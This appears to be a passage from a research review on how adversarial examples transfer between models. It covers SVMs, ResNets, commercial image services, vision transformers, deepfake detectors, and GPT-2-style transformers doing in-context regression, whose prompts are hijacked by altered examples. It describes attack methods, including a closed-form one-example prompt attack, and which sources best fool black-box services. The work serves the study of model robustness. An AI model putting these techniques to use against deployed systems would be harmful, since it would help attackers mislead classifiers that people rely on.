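It labels all three correctly, whereas the network in the published counterexample misclassifies two of them. Its output does not depend on q, so moving (0, −1) upwards along w* never changes the label. Charles and colleagues took this asymmetry as a sign that perturbations of more complex models transfer more readily.

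But v is not what a gradient attack on the network would find. At (0, −1) both ReLUs are inactive, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. If noise first moved the point far enough sideways to activate a unit, the gradient would be (1, 0) or (−1, 0). These are the results of a step of length 2 from (0, −1):

| Direction of the step | Maximum-margin linear classifier | Two-layer network |
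|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's gradient, (0, 1) | Fooled | Correct |
| Network's gradient once a unit is active, (1, 0) | Correct | Fooled |
| Difference between two training points, (1, 2) | Fooled | Fooled |

Neither model's gradient transfers to the other. The direction that fools both comes from the data, and finding it doesn't require training a network. The theorem therefore compares a linear classifier's gradient with a difference between data points, rather than examples made on a simple source model with examples made on a complex one. It does not contradict the depth experiments, which measured how well gradient attacks transfer.

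Charles and colleagues also suggest, more modestly, that adversarial directions transfer more easily to classifiers with less complicated decision boundaries. This suggestion concerns the target classifier, and it fits the proofs better. A perturbation only has to leave one half-space to fool a linear classifier, while a more complicated boundary can bend away from the perturbation's direction.

### Digit experiments with SVMs and deeper networks

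To see whether the pattern holds beyond two layers, Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs on MNIST. The networks had the design of the MNIST example supplied with PyTorch, a widely used software library. Each model had its own random set of 10,000 training images. The researchers made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images per model with a 40-step iterative attack, at 40 size limits from 0.01 to 0.40 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They then tested all 100 models on the 50,000 SVM examples, the 50,000 network examples and 50,000 random perturbations at each limit. The paper plots the average accuracies without listing them, but the order is clear:

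| Target | Most effective | Next | Least effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMs | SVM examples | Network examples | Random perturbations |
| Neural networks | Network examples | SVM examples, only slightly better than random | Random perturbations |

Adversarial examples made on networks fooled SVMs much more often than random perturbations did, while those made on SVMs barely affected the networks. This apparent advantage for the more complex source is hard to interpret because the comparison changes both the source and the target. When the target was held fixed, the simpler source worked better against SVMs and the more complex source worked better against networks. Similarity between source and target explains both results, and the networks may also have been harder to fool.

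The poor transfer from SVMs to networks still conflicts with Wu and Zhu's digit results, in which a linear source was the best. The type of linear source could explain this, because strongly regularised linear SVMs were much better sources than weakly regularised ones in Demontis and colleagues' tests. Charles and colleagues do not report how strongly they regularised theirs. The targets also differed, as Wu and Zhu used fully connected networks. In another experiment, a perturbation suited to linear models fooled fully connected networks more easily than a convolutional network.

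### The difference between class means

In that experiment, Tramèr and colleagues altered the images without using a source model. They averaged the training images of each class and moved every image a fixed distance in the direction from the mean of its own class to the mean of the other class. Every target received the same altered images, so any difference in the results must come from the targets.

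They also derived a condition under which this perturbation transfers. They treat a network as a feature map φ, made up of all its layers except the last, followed by a linear classifier with weights w. Let δ be half the difference between the class means after the feature map, and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and δ. Altering an image shifts its features by

α · δ + β · δ⊥,

where δ⊥ is perpendicular to δ and has the same length. If Δ is positive and large compared with the classifier's error rate, the perturbation fools the classifier on at least some inputs when

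average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + (√(1 − Δ²) ÷ Δ) · average of |β|.

In words, the shift towards the other class must be large enough to outweigh any sideways shift. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature map that meets this condition pseudo-linear. The paper prints the factor multiplying |β| as (1 − Δ)/Δ, which is too small. For their quadratic model, the factor should be 1.69 rather than 0.96.

They tested the perturbation on threes and sevens from MNIST with a Euclidean length of 4, which left the digits easy to recognise:

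| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Pseudo-linear, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The quadratic model and the fully connected network might not meet the corrected condition, but the accuracies do not depend on that condition. The fully connected network was almost as easy to fool as the linear model and easier than the quadratic one, so depth alone gave little protection. The convolutional network was much harder to fool. Its last layer was the most closely aligned with the class means, but its earlier layers did not preserve the direction of the perturbation.

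The perturbation also worked on the Android programs in DREBIN. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

Class means may also explain why strongly regularised SVMs were good sources in Demontis and colleagues' tests. Regularisation caps each αᵢ in the formula w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. If the cap is low enough, every αᵢ reaches it, and with classes of equal size, w then points along the difference between the class means. These means change little from one training sample to the next. A weakly regularised SVM depends more on the points near its boundary, which can change a lot, so its gradient is less stable.

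### Digits on which transfer fails

Two accurate models can both be easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues first trained a linear and a quadratic model on ordinary images of the digits 3 and 7. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples made with gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

They then allowed pixels to take negative values and added a signal to two pixels near the centre of each image. In every image of a 3, one of these pixels was positive and the other negative. In every image of a 7, both had the same sign. The sign of the two pixels' product therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product, but a linear model cannot use the signal, because each pixel can be positive or negative in both classes.

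Both new models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones. Ordinary gradient examples fooled the linear model. Perturbations that changed the signs of central pixels to reverse the sign of their product fooled the quadratic model. Neither kind of perturbation transferred to the other model.

Combining the two perturbations fooled both models, so a shared adversarial direction existed even though neither attack found it. Neither model's adversarial examples transferred to the other because the models relied on different features, and the more complex model's examples did no better than the simpler model's. The data set is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set has this property.

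### Later bounds on transfer

Later researchers have tried to bound the amount of transfer instead of proving that a shared direction exists. Yao and colleagues give a bound that depends on depth and weight size, but they treat the source and target models as draws from the same distribution, so the bound cannot separate the effect of a complex source from that of a complex target.

The bound is also uninformative for an attack on a single source. Besides the complexity term, it has a term for the chance that the sampled sources are unrepresentative. Even if the N source models are independent, this second term is

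√((36β² ÷ N) · ln(4√2 ÷ δ)),

where β is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With N = 1 and δ = 0.05, it equals about 13β, although the transferability error can never exceed β. It takes 171 independent sources to bring this term below β. The theorem therefore cannot explain why one ResNet-18 is a better source than one ResNet-101.

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues tested complexity by limiting the length of each weight vector in networks of different depths. These are the accuracies after the attack for fully connected networks, in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

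| Limit on each weight vector | Shallowest | Middle | Deepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.4 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.3 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| 5.0 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 59.3 |

The shallowest network gave the strongest attack under the tightest of these limits, perhaps because tight limits prevented the deeper networks from learning the task well. It gave the weakest attack under the other two, including the loosest, where the bound would normally grow fastest with depth. These results are only weak evidence about depth, because the appendix does not name the data set or the target, and the attacks on convolutional networks hardly worked at any limit.

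Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, prove a theorem with separate complexity terms for the source and target networks. Both terms contain the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, so depth can raise or lower them, as in the bound by Yao and colleagues. But the theorem limits only the gap between an attack's transfer on training images and its transfer on new images, and an attack that transferred badly to both would also have a small gap. In their experiments, however, limiting how steeply the source's output could change and stopping training early both improved transfer.

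Other bounds use properties of the loss instead of depth. Zhang and colleagues based their account of smoothness and gradient alignment on a lower bound for transfer that includes both. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives an upper bound on the attacker's expected failure against the targets. This bound is lower when the example fools the sources more effectively, the sources' loss changes less sharply around the example, and the sources and targets are more alike, and a deep source could meet all three conditions.

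The theory in Chen and Liu's *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) does not directly involve model complexity. They assume that natural images lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. In their model, a classifier learns both the labels of regions on this surface and the surface's approximate shape, and its confidence falls as an input moves away from the surface. If the source and target have learned exactly the same shape, adversarial examples off the surface transfer even when the source is inaccurate, provided that the original image lies in a region whose label the source has learned. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the shapes are identical. When Chen and Liu replace their idealised classifiers with ReLU networks that approximate them, they can prove only that the target loses confidence, not that its answer changes.

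*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that, at certain computing budgets, some learning tasks have neither a successful defence nor a transferable attack, so no general theorem can guarantee transfer just because a task is hard to defend. The paper measures complexity by the computation available to the attacker and the defender, not by the depth of a source network.

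## Later tests on image models, including commercial services

The early experiments on depth targeted networks that the researchers had picked and could inspect. A commercial image service is a harder target because outsiders know neither its network nor its training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues tested whether simple source models still do best against services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu.

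### Three depths and four services

Mao and colleagues used two tasks: recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and labelling faces as male or female. Their main sources were ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. For each task, they trained six versions at each depth, half from random weights and half from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The training images were ordinary, randomly rotated and distorted, or partly adversarial. Nine attacks on each of the 18 networks gave 162 settings, and using VGG-16 and Inception v3 as sources brought the total to 180. With 200 images per setting, each task had 36,000 examples.

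A service returns several labels, each with a confidence score, and its labels rarely match those of ImageNet. The researchers therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class, so that "sports" could count as correct for a picture of a baseball. An image counted as misclassified if the service returned none of these labels with enough confidence. The gender test covered only three services, because Google's did not classify gender.

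### Reading the regression

To separate the effect of depth from the effects of the other choices, Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression. In simplified form, it is

misclassification rate = s + a · pretrained + b · depth34 + c · depth50 + … + error.

Here, s is a base rate for each service, and each named variable is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. Both depth variables are 0 for ResNet-18, the baseline, so b is the average difference between ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 when everything else is the same. If b were 0.05, the services would misclassify five more examples in every hundred with ResNet-34 than with ResNet-18.

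Each coefficient has a standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. An estimate within about two standard errors of zero is compatible with no effect. On object classification, b and c were both 0.002, with a standard error of about 0.003. The plausible range for the effect of ResNet-34 therefore runs from a loss of about 0.4 percentage points to a gain of about 0.8.

On gender classification, ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-18. Its coefficient was −0.019 for female faces and −0.020 for male faces, at least four standard errors from zero in both cases. Since Mao and colleagues tested every depth in the same combinations of the other choices, one can convert the coefficients back into average rates, in per cent:

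| Error by the service | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object misclassified | 13.9 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Female face labelled male | 6.3 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Male face labelled female | 7.7 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

The two-point difference is more than a quarter of ResNet-18's rate. Mao and colleagues write that ResNet-18 did better than both deeper networks on this task, but ResNet-34 was slightly better on female faces.

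The choice of attack mattered much more than depth. Adding the type of attack to the regression for objects raised the share of variation explained from 66% to 90%, and then adding depth did not change it. Three of the nine attacks search for the smallest change that fools the source model, and their examples seldom transferred. Including them in the average probably makes any effect of depth look smaller than it would under attacks that use the full size limit.

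The average also combines well-trained and poorly trained networks. After setting aside images for validation and testing, Mao and colleagues had about 4,000 training images for the object task and 8,000 for the gender task, which is very few for a 50-layer network starting from random weights. A further regression allowed the effect of depth to differ between sources with and without pretraining. Among networks trained on ordinary object images, ResNet-50 was 0.3 points worse than ResNet-18 without pretraining and 1.3 points worse with it. The evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.1), but it suggests that the flat average may hide a small disadvantage for well-trained deeper networks.

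The standard errors are probably too small as well. The object regression treats 648 misclassification rates as separate observations, although they come from only 18 trained networks. If one copy of ResNet-50 is a poor source, it can lower the results for all nine attacks and all four services. The gender result is therefore less certain than four standard errors would normally imply, and the object result does not rule out a modest effect.

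### Whether medium depth is best

Mao and colleagues concluded that as network depth increases, adversarial examples transfer better at first and then worse. The results for object images on the commercial services do not show this pattern, so the conclusion depends mainly on two further experiments with object images.

In one experiment, they used their own VGG-16 as the target. ResNet-34 was a better source than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) or ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). The p-values come from a Wilcoxon test, which takes the difference between two sources in each setting and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. Each depth had two networks, one pretrained and one not, and nine attacks were run on each, which gave 18 settings. The p-values have the same problem as the regression, because they treat repeated tests of the same two networks as independent evidence.

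In the other experiment, they attacked the commercial services with examples made on pretrained VGG networks of four depths. These are the differences in misclassification rate from VGG-11, in percentage points:

| Source | Difference from VGG-11 |
|---|---|
| VGG-13 | +0.06 |
| VGG-16 | +7.80 |
| VGG-19 | −0.03 |

VGG-16 was clearly the best source, but its advantage looks more like a peculiarity of one set of weights than an effect of depth. If transfer rose gradually to a peak at 16 layers, VGG-13 should have been at least somewhat better than VGG-11, but it was not.

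A peak in the middle can also easily occur by chance when there is only one network at each depth. If depth had no effect and the sources differed only because of their random seeds, the middle one of three networks would be the best source a third of the time. With four networks, one of the middle two would be the best half the time.

Very weak networks make poor sources, so transfer must rise with depth at first on any difficult task. Mao and colleagues found that a two-layer network like the one Demontis and colleagues had used classified only about 15% of the object images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. But ResNet-18 is well past that stage. The range from 18 to 50 layers is too narrow to show where transfer peaks, and among the five ResNets that Wu, Wang and colleagues tested against Inception v3, the one with 152 layers was the best source.

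Mao and colleagues define complexity by the number of layers and parameters, whereas Demontis and colleagues changed the regularisation and kept the size fixed, so both studies can be right. Even models within the ResNet family differ in more than their number of layers. ResNet-34 has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 (21.8 million against 11.7 million). ResNet-50 has only 17% more parameters than ResNet-34 but uses a different kind of block.

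Mao and colleagues did not measure loss variance because it would have taken too much computation for networks of this size. They could not measure the commercial models' input gradients, but they measured them for a VGG-16 of their own on the gender task. An example was more likely to fool this model if the model's input gradient at that example was larger, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues' result about vulnerable targets.

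### ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 against newer networks

*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used two ResNets with a wider gap in depth, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, among its ImageNet source models. The targets included vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them.

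All the attacks took ten steps with momentum and allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 grey levels. At every step, they averaged the gradient over 21 altered copies of the image. Liu and colleagues' attack stretches parts of each copy and tilts the whole picture as if it were seen at an angle. The table gives average success rates in per cent for this attack and three older ones (SIA, DeCoWA and OPS). It leaves out two others because the paper's tables give conflicting results for them.

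| Targets | New attack: ResNet-18 | New attack: ResNet-101 | Older attacks: ResNet-18 | Older attacks: ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and v4 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 | 94.9 | 91.8 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Swin and Visformer | 90.0 | 86.9 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| ViT, PiT and CaiT | 74.8 | 78.0 | 59.0 | 70.3 |

Liu and colleagues cite the results of their own attack as evidence that a deeper source is not always better. ResNet-18 compared less favourably under the older attacks. It was six points better than the deeper source against the DenseNet and Inception networks, but 11 points worse against ViT, PiT and CaiT. Which source was better therefore depended on the target.

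This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep sources transfer badly because their adversarial regions are narrow, since a narrow region should be a disadvantage against most targets. ResNet-101's region could be narrower and still overlap more with those of transformers, but then the similarity between ResNet-101 and the transformers, rather than the width of the region, would explain the result.

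Differences in training may also be involved. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a software library that supplies pretrained networks, now has ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and they recommend that researchers use them. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, ResNet-101 has newer weights but ResNet-18 does not, so anyone who loads the default weights for both networks changes the training method as well as the depth.

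The newer recipe includes CutMix and label smoothing. Zhang and colleagues found that both techniques made a source's gradients less aligned with those of an ordinary VGG-16 and reduced transfer. Several of the transformers in the table were also trained this way. If Liu and colleagues used the default weights, the recipe could explain why ResNet-101 did worse against the older convolutional networks but better against the transformers. Testing this would require training both ResNets with the same recipe.

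Two source models are too few to show a trend, and recent studies rarely test several sizes from one family. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark generates most of its adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, so it compares attacks rather than source model sizes. A broader test is feasible, since *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) assembled 48 ImageNet models, with at least three from almost every architecture.

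### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Adversarial examples usually transfer less well between convolutional networks and transformers than within either type. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic ten-step attack on ResNet-50 misled three other convolutional networks 29% of the time on average and four transformers 12% of the time. With GRA, one of the stronger attacks, these averages rose to 83% and 63%. The type of target can therefore affect transfer as much as depth does in most reported results, though stronger attacks reduce the difference in relative terms.

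The direction of transfer seems to matter too. Across the four attacks in the table above, examples made on ViT misled Inception v3 81% of the time, compared with 49% in the other direction. Because this comparison changes both the source and the target, it doesn't establish that transformers are better sources.

Comparing sources against the same target gives a different result. Against Inception v3, ViT was the least successful of the four other sources, while the three convolutional ones succeeded 87% to 94% of the time. Against Swin, another transformer, ViT was the best source at 86%, compared with 73% to 83% for the four convolutional networks. ViT's apparent advantage over Inception v3 came from ViT being the harder target.

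Transfer among transformers may also vary less from pair to pair. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, found success rates between 91.1% and 93.4% for every pair of different vision transformers. Transfer between its convolutional networks depended much more on the source. The study suggests that transformers develop more similar weaknesses, but success rates this high leave little room for one source to do noticeably better than another.

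### What the source and target have in common

The comparisons above don't separate the effects of architecture and training, because ready-trained networks usually differ in both. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira separated the two by training 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six network designs (three convolutional and three transformer), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all four.

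The researchers used each of the 60 detectors to make adversarial versions of 2,000 manipulated images, then tested them on the other 59, giving 3,540 source-target pairs for each attack. An example succeeded if a target that had classified the original image as fake classified the adversarial version as authentic. The attacks were AutoAttack, a standard collection of methods, and CW–EOT, which looks for perturbations that keep working when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or made noisy. Both fooled the source almost every time, so failures on the source cannot explain low transfer.

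To measure the effect of a shared property, the researchers compared pairs that matched in other relevant respects. For example, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both detectors and then compared pairs that had the same network design with pairs that did not. These are the average gains in transfer, in percentage points:

| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
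|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type, but not the exact design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight gains were statistically significant. The researchers estimated uncertainty by leaving out one detector at a time, with all its pairs, so that the many results from a single detector did not count as independent evidence. This addressed the problem that weakens Mao and colleagues' regression. However, they trained only one copy of each detector, so they could not measure variation between seeds.

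Depth was not one of the properties the study varied. The three convolutional networks belong to different families, and the two plain vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-B/16, differ in width but have the same number of layers. The study does give a sense of how large the confounding effects can be. If the effects are similar in other tasks, a shallow source that shared its pretraining with the target could do 9 or 21 points better than a deep source that did not, for that reason alone.

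The experiment also did not support a general ranking of the two types of architecture. Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.3 points lower than in the opposite direction under AutoAttack and 0.9 points higher under CW–EOT. Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. This fits the idea that the large asymmetry between ViT and Inception v3 is specific to those networks and their training.

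Average transfer was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW–EOT. But the average success rate was 96.4% when an image counted as a success if an example from any other detector, made with either attack, fooled the target. This is an upper limit, because the source is chosen for each image after seeing the results. It still shows that a source that transfers poorly on average can work well for particular images and targets.

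Pretraining does not always help transfer, however. In Mao and colleagues' object task, pretrained sources were more accurate than unpretrained ones but misled the commercial services 1.8 percentage points less often. But they were 2.0 points more likely to make a service return the same wrong label as the source. On gender classification, pretraining raised the error rates by 1.9 points for female faces and 1.3 points for male ones. Mao and colleagues concluded that no simple notion of similarity between source and target, such as similar accuracy, could explain all these results.

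An earlier medical study, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), suggests one reason for the mixed effects. It compared transfer between networks pretrained on ImageNet with transfer between networks trained from random weights. Pretraining increased transfer for eye images and X-rays but reduced it for pathology images. This pattern was the same whether or not the source and target had the same architecture. Transfer increased most for eye images, where pretraining also improved accuracy most, while pretraining did not improve accuracy on pathology images. Pretraining may therefore produce shared weaknesses mainly when both networks keep using the features they learned from it.

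When an attack uses several sources, which convolutional network it includes seems to matter even less. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* combined an ordinary convolutional network, an adversarially trained one and a transformer-like network. Replacing the ordinary network, a ResNet-50, with VGG-19, Inception v3 or DenseNet-121 had less effect than changing the mix of types. These replacements range from 19 to 121 layers, but the other two sources stayed the same and may have made up for any weakness in the replacement.

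## Transformers and graph networks of different depths

Two studies outside image recognition each trained networks of one design at several depths, with more than one network at each depth. This avoids some of the problems of comparing pretrained image networks.

### Regression from examples in a prompt

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression*, used the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but trained it on numbers instead of words. Each prompt contains 40 examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x₄₀, y₄₀), followed by a query, x_query. Every x is a list of 20 random numbers, and its label is

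yᵢ = w · xᵢ,

where w is a list of 20 hidden weights that changes from one prompt to the next. The transformer has to predict w · x_query. Its own weights stay the same while it processes the prompt, so it must work out the rule from the examples, which is called in-context learning. The labels contain no noise, so 20 examples are normally enough to determine w exactly.

The transformers had between 2 and 16 layers, all of the same width, and each trained for 500,000 steps. Each layer adds about 790,000 parameters, so the total rises from 1.7 million to 12.7 million. As with Wu and Zhu's digit networks, depth and parameter count increase together.

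The attack changes some of the examples so that the transformer gives a particular wrong answer, y_bad, to an unaltered query. In the main transfer test, it changed the x values of three examples, or 60 of the 860 numbers in the prompt. It set these values to zero and then adjusted them with 100 steps of gradient descent to bring the prediction closer to y_bad. Unlike an image attack, it had no limit on the size of the changes.

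Anwar and colleagues chose the wrong answer with the formula

y_bad = (1 − α) w · x_query + α w⊥ · x_query,

where w⊥ is perpendicular to w. With α near 0, y_bad is close to the correct answer. With α = 1, it is the answer to a different regression problem. They used two measures of error:

- targeted attack error: the average of (prediction − y_bad)²
- ground-truth error: the average of (prediction − w · x_query)².

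A perfect attack has a targeted attack error of zero. If w⊥ is typically as long as w, a model that answered correctly despite the altered examples would have a targeted attack error of about 40α², or 40 at α = 1.

When Anwar and colleagues attacked a transformer directly, its depth made no consistent difference to the result. It is therefore unlikely that deep sources transferred badly just because the attack had failed on them, which was a problem with the one-step attacks on image networks.

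### Transfer between training runs

Anwar and colleagues first tested transfer between transformers of the same depth that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks transferred well between 3-layer models and between 6-layer models, and progressively worse between deeper ones. The paper shows the errors as heat maps and doesn't list averages. Attacks on the labels of seven examples showed the same trend. The later journal version, *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, adds that the larger models performed similarly on ordinary prompts, so the poor transfer does not mean some had failed to learn the task.

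The image studies lacked this kind of experiment. However, with three seeds per depth, one unusual model can affect the result. The 16-layer models behaved anomalously throughout, and the 2-layer and 12-layer models sometimes did.

Attacks transferred well between transformers of different depths only when both models were small or medium-sized. Attacks from small models did not work well on large ones, and attacks from large models transferred poorly to every other size. A shallow source had an advantage only against fairly shallow targets, whereas in Wu and Zhu's digit tests the linear source was the best against every target and the target's depth hardly mattered.

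These attacks were also targeted, unlike those in most of the image tests. An attack could push a deep target model's prediction far from the correct value and still count as a failure if it missed the attacker's chosen value. The transfer tests report only targeted attack error, so adversarial examples made on one deep transformer may still cause errors in another more often than the results suggest.

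### Many ways to fit the same data

Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers trained from different seeds may learn different ways to solve the regression. Two methods can give the same answer to every ordinary prompt but different answers to an altered one.

Suppose each x is a single number. One method takes a single step of gradient descent from zero, and the other uses ordinary least squares, the standard formula for fitting a line:

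one-step prediction = x_query · (x₁y₁ + … + x_My_M) ÷ M

least-squares prediction = x_query · (x₁y₁ + … + x_My_M) ÷ (x₁² + … + x_M²).

The prompt has four examples, each with x = 1 and y = 2, and the query is 1. Both methods predict 2, which is correct. To make the one-step method predict 5, an attack can change the first x from 1 to 7, since (14 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 5. The effects on the two methods are:

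| Method | Ordinary prompt | Altered prompt | Squared distance from the correct answer | Squared distance from the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Least squares | 2 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 21 |

The altered example misleads both methods, but least squares moves away from the chosen answer because the large x also increases the sum of squares it divides by.

A larger model has more settings of its weights that fit the same training data, so two training runs have more room to end up with different methods. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model with p weights whose training inputs vary in only n directions. Gradient descent learns the weights along those n directions and leaves the random starting values along the other p − n directions untouched. If the learned part has squared length c and the starting values have variance s², the gradient alignment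 between two training runs is about

c ÷ (c + (p − n)s²).

With c = 10 and s² = 0.1, the alignment falls from 0.67 to 0.09 as the number of spare directions rises from 50 to 1,000. The two models agree on every input that varies only in the ways the training data did, but an attack can also change inputs in the spare directions, where each model has its own random weights.

Both models in this calculation are exactly linear, so the spare-capacity account, unlike the explanation based on linearity, does not depend on curvature. It resembles Demontis and colleagues' argument about loss variance, except that the variation comes from the seed instead of the training sample.

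The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If curvature is the problem, smoothing a single source should help. If spare capacity is the problem, combining several training runs or using more varied training data should help more, which leaves fewer directions undetermined. In image experiments, both smoothing a source and combining several sets of weights improved transfer, so both problems may be real.

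Anwar and colleagues did not measure curvature or gradient alignment, so their results don't show which account is right. But attacks from shallow transformers failed on deep ones, which fits the spare-capacity account well. A source's broad adversarial region helps little if the target uses a different method.

Anwar and colleagues used ordinary least squares as a fixed point of comparison because it has no random seed. They attacked both least squares and the transformers, then compared the two methods' predictions on the altered prompts. When the attack changed x values, the predictions were closer together on prompts altered to attack least squares than on prompts altered to attack a transformer. They infer that transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares does not share. For label attacks, the difference between the two kinds of altered prompt appeared only with the 12-layer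 and 16-layer models.

In both directions, the predictions of least squares and the transformers diverged as α increased and the chosen answer became less typical. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* uses tests on prompts unlike the training data to dispute earlier researchers' claim that transformers learn least squares on this task. Matching performance on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that two models use the same method.

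### Attacks from an exactly linear source

Anwar and colleagues also made attacks on a much simpler source, a one-layer linear transformer. It omits the softmax, the nonlinear step that normally converts attention scores into weights adding up to 1. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, had analysed how such models learn. For a prompt with M examples, the trained model's prediction is

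prediction = (1/M) · (y₁x₁ + … + y_Mx_M) · v, with v = W x_query,

where W is a matrix learned in training. This amounts to one step of gradient descent, adjusted by W. If the labels and the query stay fixed, the prediction is exactly linear in the x values that the attack changes.

That makes it possible to calculate an attack directly. Let r be the part of the prediction that comes from the other M − 1 examples. Replacing one x, whose label is y, with

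x_adv = M · (y_bad − r) · v ÷ (y · ‖v‖²)

adds exactly y_bad − r to the prediction and so produces the chosen answer. The formula works for any label except zero. A similar calculation gives an attack that changes only one label. In this way, Anwar and colleagues proved that altering a single example is enough to make the linear transformer give any answer at all.

The attack derived from the theoretical solution worked on linear transformers trained in the usual way, with a targeted attack error close to zero for every value of α. On the GPT-2-style transformers, the same attack raised the ground-truth error considerably but did not produce the chosen answer at any depth. Least squares showed the same pattern in the example with the altered x of 7.

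The most linear source transferred almost perfectly to other linear transformers but poorly to the rest. If linearity alone made a model a good source, it should have transferred better to the rest. The spare-capacity account explains the result more easily, because training leads the one-layer model to essentially one solution, while the deeper models can learn other solutions.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the linear source, because its attack changed one example, whereas the attacks between GPT-2-style models changed three. The altered example also had to be very unusual. For this task, W is about 0.66 times the identity matrix, so with typical values for everything else, x_adv is about four times as long as an ordinary x. The linearity hypothesis makes no clear prediction about changes this large.

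A deep target may have a further advantage against attacks made on other models. In *On the Robustness of Transformers Against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li et al. (2025) studied linear transformers that classify a query after misleading examples in the prompt. A well-trained model with L layers behaves like L steps of gradient descent. Li et al. proved that deeper models resist the misleading examples better, and they attribute this to the finer gradient descent steps that extra layers allow.

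Li et al. drew their misleading examples from a fixed distribution, while Anwar and colleagues tailored each direct attack to the model and found no consistent benefit from depth. Depth could therefore protect a transformer from attacks made elsewhere but not from attacks tailored to it. This would help explain why attacks from small transformers failed on large ones, although Li et al. studied a different task and a simpler transformer.

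### Graph networks with two, three and four layers

A graph network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers connected by citations. In each layer, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. A two-layer network therefore uses information from up to two links away, and a four-layer network from up to four. Adding a layer extends this range as well as adding a step of computation, so depth means something slightly different here than in a transformer.

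Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Security*, compared two-, three- and four-layer graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a basic type of graph network, on three citation networks. The smallest, Citeseer, has 2,110 papers in six subject classes, and the largest, PubMed, has 19,717 in three. The attacks added or removed links, and the results were averages over ten runs.

In their 2025 revision, Wu, Cui and colleagues say that they retrained each target on the altered graph before measuring its accuracy, so these were poisoning attacks. A target can therefore have low accuracy because it was trained on the altered links, even if it would have classified the same graph correctly with its original weights.

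The study's measure, the adversarial transferability rate (ATR), compares a transferred attack with one made specifically for the target:

ATR = (accuracy after the transferred attack − accuracy after the specific attack) ÷ accuracy after the specific attack.

If the specific attack leaves a target 60% accurate and the transferred attack leaves it 66% accurate, the ATR is 0.10. If the transferred attack leaves it 57% accurate, the ATR is −0.05. Lower values mean better transfer, and a negative value means the transferred attack reduced accuracy more than the specific attack did.

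The ATR was negative whenever the source was shallower than the target and positive whenever the source was deeper. The two-layer source had the lowest values overall, and so did the four-layer target. The 2025 revision, which added a graph of Amazon products to the data, reports the same pattern. Wu, Cui and colleagues conclude that transfer works best from small models to large ones, and they advise against deploying overly large networks as possible targets.

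The first half of the conclusion agrees with the image results on shallow sources, but the second half conflicts with the transformer experiment, in which attacks from small models worked poorly on large ones. The second half also seems to conflict with Charles and colleagues' suggestion that attacks transfer more easily to simpler targets.

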